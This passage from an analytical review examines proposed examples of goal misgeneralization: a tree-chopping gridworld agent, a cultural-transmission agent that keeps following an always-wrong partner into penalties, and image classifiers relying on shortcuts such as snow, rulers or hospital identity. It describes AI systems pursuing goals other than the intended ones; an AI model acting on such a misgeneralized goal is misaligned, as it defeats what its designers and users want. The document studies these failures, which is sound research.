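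With enough discounting, then, deforestation would be the best policy under the training objective, and the agent would have done what its designers rewarded. Shah and colleagues do not give the discount factor for this game. They say they trained the agent with the same V-MPO loss as in their CoinRun experiment, which used Song and colleagues' settings for Atari games. Song and colleagues used 0.997 for agents that learned a single game and 0.99 for agents that learned many. Both values are well above the threshold, but it is not certain that the tree-chopping agent used either.

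### Why the agent's recovery matters

The agent's recovery after the trees ran out provides better evidence. Shah and colleagues calculated the agent's "affinity" for trees, which is about 0 if it moves at random and 1 if it always chops as fast as it can. Just before the collapse, the agent had a clear affinity for trees even when only one to three were left. By the end, its affinity was near zero when six or fewer trees were left and rose sharply from seven. Most of the 256 copies of the game then had between six and nine trees standing.

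The reward code and the discount factor stayed the same throughout the run. If they had made deforestation the best policy, further training should have made the agent more likely to chop the last trees, but it stopped doing so. By the simplified calculation, leaving the sixth tree standing is the better choice only if the discount factor is above 0.98, so the final behaviour also fits an agent that gave considerable weight to later rewards. This is not a proof, because training doesn't always find the best policy, but it makes heavy discounting an unlikely explanation. The team picked the published run at random and saw the same pattern with other seeds.

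In another version, they set the minimum chance of a new tree to zero. The agent again cut down every tree, and this time it could never recover. The difference between zero and one in a million has a negligible effect on the agent's incentives, so the recovery in the first version is evidence that the objective was sound in the second too.

The slow recovery casts doubt on whether the agent was capable of sustainable chopping when the trees ran out. But the agent had very little to learn from. If all 256 copies were bare, a new tree would appear somewhere only about once every 3,900 steps, and the agent might then chop it straight away. Agents can also keep habits after the conditions that produced them have changed. Brown and Young trained agents to reach one object, then trained them for another 3 million steps to reach a different one, and the agents still valued features of the first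 object that the second lacked.

Some readers saw no wrong goal here. One argued that the agent succeeded at the intended goal but lacked foresight, since it could learn continuously and needed only one disaster to find the right strategy. The objection is serious because, before the collapse, the agent had little experience of grids with few trees and could not have known that new ones would almost stop appearing. An agent with the right goal, to chop as many trees as possible over the long run, might have made the same mistake because it had a wrong idea of how trees grow. Since the early behaviour fits both explanations, the game is a weaker example than the monster gridworld, where the agent could see that there were no monsters left and had already eaten apples.

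*Reproducing the tree gridworld for investigating goal misgeneralization* (2024), a report on a student project, states that Shah and colleagues confirmed they had released no code for the game. The project rebuilt the game from its published description, with more elaborate graphics and a different training algorithm. The agent had begun to learn, but the project had not yet reproduced the deforestation. A longer run was planned, at an estimated cost of about £45 for 30 hours on a rented graphics processor.

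## Cultural-transmission agents that follow a wrong partner

Shah and colleagues designed the monster gridworld to produce a wrong goal and adjusted it until they got a clear result. The agent in their coloured-spheres example, by contrast, came from another DeepMind project, which aimed to train agents to pick up knowledge by watching others, an ability known as cultural transmission. *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues, 2022) describes the agent's training. A revised account appeared in a journal as *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission* (2023).

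### Spheres in a hidden order

The agent moves through a simulated three-dimensional world with bumpy ground, obstacles and several large coloured spheres. In each episode a program picks a circular order of the spheres at random. The agent earns points by entering them in that order or in exactly the reverse order:

- The first sphere it enters always earns +1.
- Each later sphere earns +1 if it comes next in the order.
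- A wrong sphere costs 1 point, and the agent continues as if that sphere were its first.
- Re-entering the sphere it has just left earns nothing.

Suppose the order is A, B, C, D, E. An agent that enters A and then B has two points and should go on to C. If it enters E instead, it loses a point, but it can then continue to either A or D for a reward.

Five spheres allow 12 circular orders, counting each order and its reverse as one, so a blind guess is right one time in 12. The agent cannot see the correct order. Its main input comes from a 14-by-14 grid of simulated laser beams, which give the type and distance of whatever they hit and the colour of any sphere. It also receives the reward from the previous step, so in principle it can notice a mistake.

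In training, the agent has a partner, a scripted bot that visits the spheres in the correct order, so the agent can learn the order by watching it. The agent gets reward only for the spheres it enters itself, not for staying near the partner or copying it.

### How the agent learned to follow

The training method, MEDAL-ADR, is named after its components. M stands for memory, a part of the network that carries information from one step to the next. E is the expert partner. D is dropout, which gives the partner a small chance at every step of vanishing or, if it is already gone, returning. At the initial setting, this happens about once every 90 steps in episodes of 1,800 steps. AL is the attention loss, an auxiliary loss that trains the network to predict where the partner is. ADR is automatic domain randomization, a curriculum that widens the range of training worlds as the agent improves.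 It varies the size and bumpiness of the world, the density of obstacles, the partner's speed and how often the partner comes and goes.

The team measured cultural transmission by comparing the agent's scores when the partner is present throughout the episode (A_full), for the first half only (A_half) and not at all (A_solo). If E is the partner's own score, the measure is

CT = ½ · (A_full − A_solo) / E + ½ · (A_half − A_solo) / E.

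Suppose the partner scores 20. An agent that can only follow scores 20 with the partner, 0 alone, and 10 if the partner leaves halfway, so its CT is 0.75. If it can also remember the order after the partner leaves, it scores 20 when the partner leaves halfway, so its CT is 1. An agent that works out the order by itself scores 20 in all three cases, so its CT is 0.

The team first trained an agent without a curriculum, in a small empty world with four spheres. After a period of little progress, the agent learned to follow the partner, and its CT rose to about 0.75. It then learned to remember the order, which brought its CT close to 1. Finally, its CT fell towards 0 while its score continued to rise. The agent had learned to test spheres, infer the order from the rewards and then visit them more efficiently than the partner, which passes through the centre of each sphere even though touching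 the edge is enough.

This independent agent would probably have coped with a bad partner, but Bhoopchand and colleagues wanted one that learned from others. Their training curriculum makes the worlds harder when cultural transmission (CT) rises above 0.85 and easier when it falls below 0.75. They explain that they had to control the difficulty "so that social learning is always better than independence". They say they avoided the independent phase for expediency, given their project's focus on social learning.

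They also removed the ingredients one at a time to find out what each contributed.

| What the team removed | Result |
|---|---|
| The partner, and with it dropout and the attention loss | The agent avoided the spheres and scored 0 |
| Memory | The agent scored 0 |
| The attention loss | The agent treated the partner as background and scored 0 |
| Dropout, so that the partner was always visible | The agent followed, but could not continue once the partner left |
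| The gradual widening of the curriculum, with the full range of worlds available from the start | CT was about half as high |
| The whole curriculum, with the hardest worlds from the start | The agent hardly learned |

The result in the first row arises because an agent that enters five spheres at random loses about 0.2 points per visit in the long run. Early in training, it therefore does better by avoiding the spheres, even though it can find the order by trial and error. The partner gets it past this stage by showing that some visits are worth making.

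### The test with a partner that is always wrong

Bhoopchand and colleagues were the first to give the agent a wrong partner. They wanted to confirm that information passed from partner to agent. Both directions around the circle earn the same reward, so in one test the partner showed only one direction. In 1,000 trials, every correct cycle the agent completed went in that direction. In another test, the partner showed an incorrect path for half the episode and then disappeared. The agent followed the partner and kept repeating the incorrect path alone.

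Shah and colleagues tested this observation systematically. They placed the trained agent in 32-by-32-metre worlds with obstacles and five spheres, and stopped the partner from dropping out. They paired the agent with the usual expert, a bot that behaved randomly, or an "anti-expert" that always went to an incorrect next sphere, and ran each pairing with 100 random seeds.

The agent did about as well as the expert when paired with it. When paired with the anti-expert, the agent kept following it and accumulating penalties, even though each penalty was among the agent's inputs, and did far worse than it would have by moving at random. Shah and colleagues chose the videos of both pairings at random, whereas for CoinRun and the monster gridworld they showed hand-picked videos first.

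The expert pairing is an important control because the test worlds were larger than the training worlds. According to the supplement to *Learning Few-Shot Imitation as Cultural Transmission*, the agent the team analysed had trained on worlds 20 to 26 metres wide. The agent's success with the expert rules out the larger worlds as the cause of the failure. Shah and colleagues tested an existing agent and did not train new ones, so the 100 seeds don't show how often training would produce such an agent.

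The two tests also help identify what the agent had learned. In their blog post, Shah and colleagues describe its goal as following the partner, but an agent with only that goal would have no reason to continue after the partner had gone. Their paper describes the goal as imitating the demonstration, which fits better but is still incomplete, because Bhoopchand and colleagues did not determine whether the agent remembers the order of the spheres or just a path across the ground. They suggest testing this by moving the spheres when the partner disappears.

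### An intended goal with two versions

Shah and colleagues list the intended goal as navigating to rewarding points and the misgeneralized goal as imitating the demonstration. But Bhoopchand and colleagues, who trained the agent, were trying to achieve imitation. They state at the outset that they want an agent capable of cultural transmission from humans, and they count the agent's perfect agreement with the partner's direction as a success. Google DeepMind (2022) also described the project as a procedure for training an agent capable of cultural transmission.

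The team's measure, CT, is high even when an agent copies a bad partner. Suppose the anti-expert scores −20, the agent copies it and also scores −20, and the agent would score 0 alone. The first fraction in the formula is then (−20 − 0) / −20 = 1, the same as for an agent that follows a perfect expert. The team meant the formula for competent partners, so this isn't a mistake in their results. But they also used CT to control the curriculum and to help choose which stage of training to analyse, and both uses favoured an agent that depended on its partner.

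Still, the code had always rewarded agents for visiting the right spheres, so Shah and colleagues did not invent that goal. Bhoopchand and colleagues also wrote that the best policy was to find a correct order, either by experimenting or by watching an expert, and then keep to it. They valued imitation because it helps an agent score, and it no longer does that when an agent follows its partner into one penalty after another.

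The decision to judge this agent by how it handled a bad partner came later. Bhoopchand and colleagues did not train it for that, but they recognized the failure. They class it as "objective misgeneralisation", citing Shah and colleagues for the idea, and explain, "This is unsurprising since the agent has only encountered near-perfect experts in training." Edward Hughes, a member of Bhoopchand's team, had drawn Shah and colleagues' attention to the case.

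The intended goal is therefore less clear than in CoinRun, where there was no competing aim. The behaviour can count as a failure if the reward code defines the goal, but if the project's purpose defines it, the team arguably got the imitator it wanted and then used it with the wrong partner.

### A training signal for watching the partner

The reward was not the only thing that shaped the network. At each step in which the partner was visible, the network had to estimate the partner's position relative to the agent. If p is the true position and p̂ the estimate, training minimized

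(reinforcement learning loss) + 10 · |p̂ − p|,

where |p̂ − p| adds up the errors in the three coordinates. The factor of 10 does not mean that this signal was ten times as important as the reward, because the two terms are on different scales. But Bhoopchand and colleagues tried several weights and found that a higher one made the agent pay more attention to the expert.

Shah and colleagues disclose the auxiliary loss and correctly point out that it includes no explicit reward for following. An agent that stood still and tracked the partner perfectly would have no prediction error but earn no points. The loss also doesn't distinguish between a partner worth following and one worth avoiding, since the agent needs to know where the partner is in either case.

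The loss still had a large effect on what the agent learned. Without it, the agent never learned to use its partner. Bhoopchand and colleagues could also predict from a few neurons whether the partner was present, but only in agents trained with the loss. *Emergent Social Learning via Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020), an earlier study that used a flat version of the game, also found that agents improved by learning from experts only if they had an auxiliary loss that helped them model what the experts were doing.

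So this agent learned to imitate from both correct rewards and a second signal that made the partner's position easy to use. Someone who knew only the reward function would have no reason to expect the agent to develop a preference for partners rather than for, say, spheres of a certain colour.

But the loss can't be the whole explanation. The agent in the small empty world trained with the same loss and became independent of its partner. Removing the loss from the standard set-up produced an agent that scored nothing, not one with the intended goal. The loss made it possible for the agent to learn from its partner, but the training worlds determined whether it later became independent.

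### Partners that were never wrong

Training varied the partner's speed and made it come and go, but the partner never visited the spheres in a wrong order. The team later tested the agent with random movements added to the partner, and it could still learn the order when up to 30 percent of the partner's movement was noise. This differs from showing the agent a wrong order, because a noisy partner still heads to the right spheres and is still worth following.

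A calculation with invented figures shows how much depends on whether wrong partners are possible at all. Imagine a reasoner that wants to visit the right spheres and starts with a 1 percent suspicion that its partner is wrong. If the partner is wrong, following it brings a penalty 90 percent of the time. If the partner is right, there is still a 2 percent chance of a penalty, because the reasoner may stumble into another sphere. After one penalty, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the partner is wrong as

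(0.01 × 0.9) / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.02) = 0.009 / 0.0288 ≈ 0.31.

A second penalty raises the suspicion from 0.31 to about 0.95. The table repeats the calculation for a much smaller initial suspicion and for one of zero.

| Initial probability that the partner is wrong | After one penalty | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 31% | 95% | 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 0.4% | 17% | 90% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

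A reasoner that starts with even a one-in-10,000 suspicion that its partner is wrong becomes nearly certain of it after three penalties. If it starts with zero suspicion, it has to attribute every penalty to its own clumsiness, however many it gets.

The agent did not carry out this calculation, and its network need not contain a number for the partner's reliability. But Bhoopchand and colleagues suggest that this kind of training produces a network that behaves roughly like an ideal Bayesian reasoner in the situations it trains on. No partner was wrong in those situations. A Bayesian reasoner that took zero as its prior probability of a wrong partner would keep following the anti-expert, as the agent did.

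This makes it harder to say what went wrong. An agent that aims for the right spheres but cannot tell when its partner is wrong behaves just like one that aims to imitate. Shah and colleagues argue that the agent could, in principle, easily detect that it was visiting the wrong spheres, since it receives its past rewards as an input. Those rewards did contain the information, but they were never useful during training as evidence about the partner, so nothing pushed the network to learn to use them that way.

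### Whether following was the best policy in training

While the partner was visible, watching it was the easiest way to learn the order. Copying the partner's exact path was not optimal, since the independent agent took shorter routes. But an agent that took shorter routes and still visited the spheres in the partner's order would have failed in the same way with the anti-expert.

An agent could always adopt the partner's order. A more cautious agent would do so until it got two penalties in a row, then work out the order itself. With partners that are always right, the two behave almost identically. Under the invented figures, two accidental penalties in a row happen about once in 2,500 pairs of visits, and the cautious agent then wastes some time checking a good partner. Training therefore gave no reward for caution and may have slightly favoured always following the partner.

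As in CoinRun, the rewards contained no information about which goal was right. But CoinRun's designers had not set out to make agents run to the right, whereas Bhoopchand and colleagues deliberately made sure that following earned more reward than acting independently. Anyone who counts the training worlds as part of the objective, as Wentworth does, will conclude that the agent did what the objective required. Still, no single reward was wrong, because the code never gave a reward for a wrong sphere and penalized every one in the test.

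Discounting does not explain the failure either. Training used a discount factor of 0.99387, so a reward about 113 steps away counts for half. That could matter if finding the order meant accepting losses first and gains much later. But consider a player with perfect memory who ignores the partner and chooses each of five spheres sensibly, given the results so far. Averaged over the 12 possible orders, one such strategy earns the following.

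| Visit | Average reward |
|---|---|
| First | 1 |
| Second and third | 0 |
| Fourth and fifth | 1/3 |
| Sixth and seventh | 5/6 |
| Eighth and later | 1 |

The player incurs just under two penalties on average before it knows the order, and no visit has a negative average reward. Experimenting therefore beats standing still at any discount factor. In the test with the anti-expert, a much better score was available from the start.

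### Whether the agent could have done better

A good player could have scored higher, but this agent may not have been able to. When Bhoopchand and colleagues left it without a partner for a whole episode, it couldn't solve the task. Their curriculum had kept it from becoming independent, so it may never have learned to find a correct order by trial and error.

This is a problem for the definition used by Shah and colleagues, which requires the system to be capable of what the intended goal demands. They list two capabilities for this agent, navigating the world and imitating another agent. Neither is enough to find the right order when the partner is wrong. If the agent could not find the order without a correct partner, part of its failure was due to capability misgeneralization, or simply to never having had that skill.

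One reply is that the agent didn't need this skill to avoid most of the damage. It knew how to move around without touching the spheres, so it could have stopped entering them after the first few penalties. Continuing to collect avoidable penalties is worse than failing at a hard task. Their definition also allows for brief tuning. A similar agent learned to experiment in the small world, so a little extra training might have been enough here too. Nobody reported trying this, though the result would largely settle whether the case meets their definition. The case more easily meets the definition of Langosco and colleagues, which has no such condition.

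### Training with unreliable partners

Bhoopchand and colleagues propose training the agent with a wider variety of partners, including "noisy experts and experts with objectives that are different from the agent's". They expect that the agent would then learn "a selective social learning strategy", deciding whom to learn from and when to explore alone. Both versions of their paper contain this proposal, but neither includes a test of it.

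The remedy may be harder than the Bayesian example suggests. If one training partner in 100 were wrong, an ideal reasoner would need only two penalties to become suspicious. But a network learns this response only if the lost reward is large enough to affect training. Suppose an agent that trusts everyone scores −20 with a wrong partner, while a cautious one scores 15. With one wrong partner in 100, trusting everyone lowers the average score by only 0.35 points per episode, from roughly 20. As with the distinguishing mazes in the rebuilt keys-and-chests game, training might need many wrong partners, or a way of choosing them by regret.

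Related work offers some evidence on both sides of whether training with flawed partners teaches agents not to follow them. In *Emergent Social Learning via Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, agents that learned from imperfect experts did better than agents that trained alone but worse than agents with near-perfect experts. Only one of five training runs produced an agent that surpassed its imperfect teachers, so exposure to mistakes does not automatically teach an agent to avoid them. *Peer Learning* (2023) is more encouraging. Its agents learned in groups, and each could consider actions that the others suggested. The groups isolated malicious members, while honest but weak members could still help the others improve. Unlike the agents in the spheres task, these agents exchange explicit suggestions, but the result shows that agents can learn whom to ignore if bad advice is part of their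 training.

Another option is to preserve the agent's ability to act without a partner. *Artificial Generational Intelligence* (Cook, 2024) found that balancing social and independent learning allowed agents to build on what earlier generations had learned. An agent trained this way would at least have its independent learning to fall back on when its partner failed.

### What an unplanned case adds

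Apart from the language model InstructGPT, this is the only example that Shah and colleagues describe as found "in the wild". In a comment on *more examples of goal misgeneralization*, Rohin Shah wrote that such examples involved "no coaxing at all", in contrast to the repeated adjustments to the monster gridworld. The agent with the spheres came from a large training run by people with another aim, and it had the problem before anyone looked for it. This matters because critics of the built examples can always say that the failure exists only in games designed to produce it.

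But only the agent was found, since the anti-expert was a deliberate test. A partner that is always wrong is also an extreme choice, like moving the coin in CoinRun. The agent is hardly typical of agents in general, because the team had worked hard to make it rely on its partner.

The case also doesn't show how common the problem is, because there is no count of the other systems in which researchers looked for such a failure and found none, or never looked.

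This unplanned case is also harder to audit than CoinRun. The agent with the spheres was trained with an auxiliary loss and a curriculum that favoured dependence on a partner, and the project's own goal was close to the supposed wrong goal. Realistic training often involves complications like these, which is a reason to study such systems. But they also make it harder to rule out explanations other than a wrong goal learned from correct rewards, so the example works better as a warning to designers than as proof that goal misgeneralization can happen.

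## Image classifiers trained on true labels

Using image classifiers avoids arguments about episode lengths and discount factors. Classifiers learn by supervised learning, in which a program trains on examples, each labelled with the right answer. A classifier might train on photographs labelled "wolf" or "husky" until its answers match the labels, and then sort new photographs.

A label is easier to verify than a reward function because checking it only requires comparing one picture with one answer. The classifier takes no actions, so its answers don't affect which picture comes next, and no cut-off or discounting can change which answer is best. The right answer is often clear even for pictures unlike those in training. For example, "wolf" is still the correct label for a picture of a wolf on a beach.

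Classifiers still fail much as the CoinRun agent did, by relying on a shortcut, which is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not in general. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) argues that many of deep learning's problems result from shortcuts, and that animals and students may take them too. Shah and colleagues list four image classifiers from earlier research as examples of goal misgeneralization. The first thing to check is whether the classifiers' labels were true, which is a separate question from whether a classifier has a goal at all.

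### A proof with two features

A small example proves that true labels are not enough. Each input is a pair of numbers, and the right label y is always the sign of the first, +1 or −1. In training, the first number (the true feature) equals y and the second (the shortcut) equals 3y, so the training points are (1, 3), labeled +1, and (−1, −3), labeled −1.

A linear classifier multiplies the two numbers by weights w₁ and w₂, adds the results, and answers with the sign of the total. The total multiplied by y is called the margin, and it is positive when the answer is right. Here the margin is the same for every training point:

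y · (w₁y + w₂ · 3y) = w₁ + 3w₂.

Many pairs of weights make this positive. Both (1, 0), which uses only the true feature, and (0, 1), which uses only the shortcut, classify every training point correctly.

A maximum-margin classifier chooses the weights with the largest margin among all those of the same overall size, say w₁² + w₂² = 1. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

w₁ + 3w₂ ≤ √(1² + 3²) · √(w₁² + w₂²) = √10 ≈ 3.16,

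and the two sides are equal only when the weights are in the ratio 1 to 3. The true feature alone would give a margin of 1, and the shortcut alone a margin of 3.

Now suppose the shortcut reverses, so that new inputs have the form (y, −3y). With weights of 1 and 3, the classifier's total is

1 · y + 3 · (−3y) = y(1 − 9) = −8y.

On the new inputs, its sign is always the opposite of y, so every answer is wrong. Yet every training label was right, and the labelling rule gives the right answer for the new inputs too.

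Designers can get this result without asking for the largest margin. Classifiers usually train by reducing the log-loss, a penalty of log(1 + e^(−m)) for an example with margin m. Here, each training step adds a positive multiple of (1, 3) to the weights, so a classifier that starts with weights of zero keeps them in the ratio 1 to 3 throughout. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, use the more general result that training on the log-loss moves a linear classifier towards the maximum-margin solution whenever the classifier can get all its training examples right.

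The classifier fails here because the shortcut, 3y, is larger than the true feature, y. If the shortcut equals ky, the reversed total is y(1 − k²), which has the wrong sign only when k is above 1, so rescaling the true feature to 10y would fix the classifier. But the difference in size can correspond to something real in a picture. Suppose an animal takes up one pixel and the background nine, and every pixel equals y in training. The maximum-margin classifier weights all ten pixels equally. When the background reverses, the total is again y(1 − 9), which has the wrong sign because the background has more pixels than the animal.

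A more serious limitation is that nothing in the training data identifies the first number as the right one to use. CoinRun has the same problem, because its rewards fitted two goals equally well. The proof shows that a learner can pick up the wrong rule from true labels, but only in a case where the training data could not determine which rule was right.

Ease of learning can also determine which features a network uses. *One-Pixel Shortcut (2022)* summarizes research that found that neural networks tend to learn easy features instead of those that make up the object, as long as the easy ones are enough to classify correctly. It gives the example of networks trained on pictures to which researchers have added specially designed noise. These networks do terribly on ordinary pictures, probably because the noise provides textures that are easy to learn. The noise changes the pictures but not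 the labels, so wrong labels can't explain the failure. This preference for easy features, often called simplicity bias, played no part in the proof, since both numbers were equally simple to use.

### Wolves, huskies and snow

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, ran the best-known experiment of this kind with real photographs. They trained a classifier on 20 photographs, picked by hand so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did, and then tested it on 60 more. It predicted "wolf" if there was snow, or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose.

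There is little reason to doubt the labels, since someone only had to name the animal in 20 photographs. As in the proof, the shortcut gave the correct label for every one. The researchers deliberately trained a bad classifier to test whether people would notice. They showed 27 graduate students ten of its answers, including mistakes on a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. Ten of the students trusted it to work well in the real world. After seeing which parts of the pictures it relied on, only three did.

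The wolf classifier is a sound example of a wrong rule learned from true labels, but nobody has shown that it could have learned the right one. It was a simple linear method applied to the output of an early layer of an existing network, and early layers mostly detect edges, colours and textures. With only 20 training photographs, it might not have been able to tell a wolf from a husky even if snow had been equally common in photographs of both. The definition used by Shah and colleagues requires the system to be capable of the intended task, but the only capability they list for this classifier is detecting image features. Langosco and colleagues warn that failures of skill and failures of goal are hard to separate in supervised learning.

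Ribeiro and colleagues also report a less famous case in which nobody deliberately put the shortcut in the training data. They trained a classifier to sort posts from two internet discussion groups, one about Christianity and one about atheism, and then tested it on web pages about the same subjects.

| Classifier | Accuracy on posts from the same groups | Accuracy on web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the original posts | 94.0% | 57.3% |
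| Trained after removing many unreliable features | 88.6% | 69.0% |

The web pages were evenly divided between the two subjects, so guessing would have scored 50 percent. The unreliable features included authors' names and information in the post headers.

The labels accurately record the group in which each post appeared, so a post by a Christian who joins an argument in the atheism group is labeled "atheism". An author's name is excellent evidence of where a post appeared, and a classifier that uses it is predicting exactly what the labels describe. The case therefore demonstrates a harmful shortcut, but one learned from labels that correctly described something slightly different from what the researchers cared about.

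### Rulers beside skin lesions

*Dermatologist-level classification of skin cancer with deep neural networks* (Esteva, Kuprel et al., 2017) describes a network, trained on 129,450 images, that matched at least 21 dermatologists at recognizing skin cancer. In Dermatology Times' *The artificial brain as doctor*, Roberto Novoa, a dermatologist on the research team, said the algorithm was more likely to call a lesion cancer if the picture contained a ruler. Pictures with rulers in the team's dataset were more likely to show malignant lesions because, according to The Daily Beast, dermatologists tend to measure only the lesions that worry them.

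The images from Stanford's hospital and some specialist collections had biopsy results. Dermatologists had labelled the images from open online collections, sometimes without a biopsy. The team set aside biopsy-proven images for its final tests, so the test labels were more reliable than many of the training labels.

*Effects of Label Noise on Deep Learning-Based Skin Cancer Classification* compared networks trained on dermatologists' labels with networks trained on biopsy results, using 804 images of melanomas and harmless moles. Accuracy was about 75 percent when networks were trained and tested on dermatologists' labels and 74 percent when they were trained and tested on biopsy results, but it fell to about 64 percent when the training and test labels were of different kinds. The networks trained on dermatologists' labels had partly learned to predict the dermatologists' opinions, including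 mistaken ones.

If a dermatologist worries about a harmless lesion, measures it with a ruler and labels it malignant, the ruler in the image predicts the label better than the lesion does. A network that relies on the ruler is then fitting a false label, which is closer to specification gaming than to goal misgeneralization.

Biopsies remove the false labels, but a classifier trained on the correct ones may still have reason to rely on rulers. Esteva and colleagues note that dermatologists judge a lesion by more than its appearance. They may have felt it, or know that it has changed. If they reach for a ruler because of something the photograph doesn't show, the ruler's presence adds information about whether the lesion is cancer. Even an ideal classifier would then use it, as long as dermatologists kept measuring lesions for that reason.

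Better datasets have a related difficulty, because doctors can't cut out every harmless mole to check it. *Boosting wisdom of the crowd for medical image annotation using training performance* describes how the organizers of a 2018 skin-image competition labeled the images. Tissue examination confirmed every malignant lesion. For benign lesions, the organizers also accepted a specialized form of microscopy, expert consensus, or follow-up images that showed no change over two years.

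The two articles on the ruler case also don't report how accurate the network was with and without rulers. The evidence for ink markings on the skin is somewhat better. *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images* cites a study in which a network rated several harmless moles as more suspicious when markings were next to them, which significantly reduced the share of harmless moles it correctly cleared.

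Shah and colleagues describe the network's wrong goal as detecting rulers, which is too strong. In one of the Stanford team's checks, the network sorted lesions into nine groups of diseases with 55 percent accuracy, slightly better than two dermatologists. The presence of a ruler isn't enough to distinguish nine groups, so the network had evidently learned a lot about skin and gave some weight to rulers as well.

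### Pneumonia and the hospital

The pneumonia case has much better figures. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. The labels marked pneumonia in 34.2 percent of the X-rays from Mount Sinai in New York, compared with 1.2 percent from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0 percent from Indiana.

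The performance measure was the AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A network trained on X-rays from both Mount Sinai and the NIH scored 0.931 on new X-rays from those two places, but only 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. A rule that ignored the image and ranked every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient scored 0.861.

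A network trained to identify which hospital system an X-ray came from was correct for more than 99.9 percent of Mount Sinai and NIH images. It didn't need the metal tokens that technicians place in the picture to mark left and right, which differ between hospitals. On average, about 36 of the 49 regions of an NIH image were each enough to identify its source.

The labels are the weak point, because they came from radiologists' written reports and nobody examined the patients again for the study. People read the Indiana reports and assigned labels, while a program searched the NIH reports using handwritten rules. For Mount Sinai, the team labelled 405 reports by hand and trained a second program to label the rest. The team counted a Mount Sinai case as positive whenever the radiologist explicitly mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, a looser standard than the other two hospital systems used.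 Zech and colleagues also point out that an X-ray alone can't establish pneumonia, because the diagnosis depends on the patient's symptoms as well.

If a radiologist at each hospital sees the same faint shadow and writes that pneumonia is possible, the Mount Sinai label will be positive, but the NIH label may well be negative. A classifier can then match both labels only by taking the hospital into account. The network may therefore have learned to identify the hospital partly because the labelling rule depended on it.

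In their most informative experiment, the team kept the labelling methods fixed. They assembled groups of 10,000 Mount Sinai and 10,000 NIH patients, each with an overall pneumonia rate of 5 percent, and varied only how the cases were divided between the hospitals.

| Share with pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Share at the NIH | AUC on new X-rays from the same hospitals | AUC on X-rays from Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
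| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the hospital an image came from did not help predict pneumonia, the network did equally well on images from the hospitals it was trained on and on images from Indiana. As the hospital became more predictive, scores rose at the training hospitals and fell in Indiana. The Indiana scores are imprecise because that collection had only 39 cases of pneumonia, but the pattern holds in both directions. This is strong evidence that networks use the hospital when it helps them predict.

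On the training data, however, the classifier was right to use the hospital as evidence. Suppose an ambiguous X-ray should raise the probability of pneumonia from 5 percent to 50 percent. By Bayes' rule, the same X-ray should raise it from 9.9 percent to 68 percent at a hospital where pneumonia is common, and from 0.1 percent to only 2 percent at one where it is rare. An ideal doctor who knew these rates would also take the hospital into account. The classifier fails when it relies on that evidence in a place where it no longer applies.

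The network trained on both hospitals' data also did more than "detect the hospital", the phrase Shah and colleagues use. In Indiana, it scored higher than networks trained on either hospital alone, which scored 0.725 and 0.756. The case is a good warning for hospitals, but it can't show that a classifier learns the wrong thing from true labels.

### Faces and criminal records

The fourth example fails most clearly. In 2016, Wu and Zhang published a controversial attempt to use photographs of people's faces to predict whether they were criminals. According to Shah and colleagues, who make clear that they don't endorse such research, critics suggested that the people in the "non-criminal" photographs were smiling and those in the "criminal" ones were frowning, so the classifier may have learned to detect smiles.

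Labels for this task have to come from police or court records, which are not true labels of criminality. Even an accurate record shows what an authority suspected or decided, and people who have committed crimes without being caught have no record. A picture of a wolf shows that the animal is a wolf, but there is no reason to think that a face shows whether someone is a criminal. If it doesn't, the classifier had no right rule to learn instead. The smile explanation is also only a suggestion about a possible bias in the dataset, so no shortcut has been demonstrated either.

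### Waterbirds and coloured digits

Researchers often study shortcuts using standard datasets in which the shortcut is known. In Waterbirds, the task is to classify pictures of birds as waterbirds or landbirds. Most waterbirds appear in front of water and most landbirds in front of land, but the test set includes many birds on the other background. In CelebA, the task is to classify hair colour in photographs of celebrities. Puli and colleagues use both as examples of tasks in which one feature completely determines the label. That feature is the bird's body in Waterbirds and the hair in CelebA. They cite earlier work in which classifiers trained on such tasks relied on the shortcut and did worse than chance where it no longer held.

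These tasks come much closer to providing an existence proof, because a picture of a bird shows which kind of bird it is. Hair color is less clear-cut, since there is no sharp line between blond and brown. But even when the labeling rule is correct, individual pictures can be mislabeled, and a few errors can matter a lot in a dataset like this.

Suppose a dataset has 500 waterbirds and 500 landbirds, and 95 percent of each are on their usual background. Only 25 waterbirds are on land. If 2 percent of all labels are wrong, about ten of the 475 landbirds on land will be labeled "waterbird". More than a quarter of the roughly 34 pictures labeled as waterbirds on land would then really show landbirds. These rare pictures should teach a classifier to ignore the background, and researchers use the same category to test whether it has. Someone who knew only the overall error rate of 2 percent would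 miss this problem. The Waterbirds dataset can serve as an existence proof only if someone has checked the labels of the birds on unusual backgrounds.

The coloured digits benchmark, in its usual form, can't serve as an example of a classifier trained on true labels. The digits are handwritten and come in two colours, and the classifier has to sort them into low and high digits by shape, with colour as a shortcut. The benchmark's designers deliberately mislabelled some of the digits so that colour would predict the labels better than shape does.

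To calculate how this affects the ideal classifier, suppose that one label in four is wrong and that colour matches the label in 85 percent of training examples, whether or not that label is correct.

| Rule | Accuracy in training | Accuracy when colour matches only 10% of labels |
|---|---|---|
| Go by shape | 75% | 75% |
| Go by colour | 85% | 10% |

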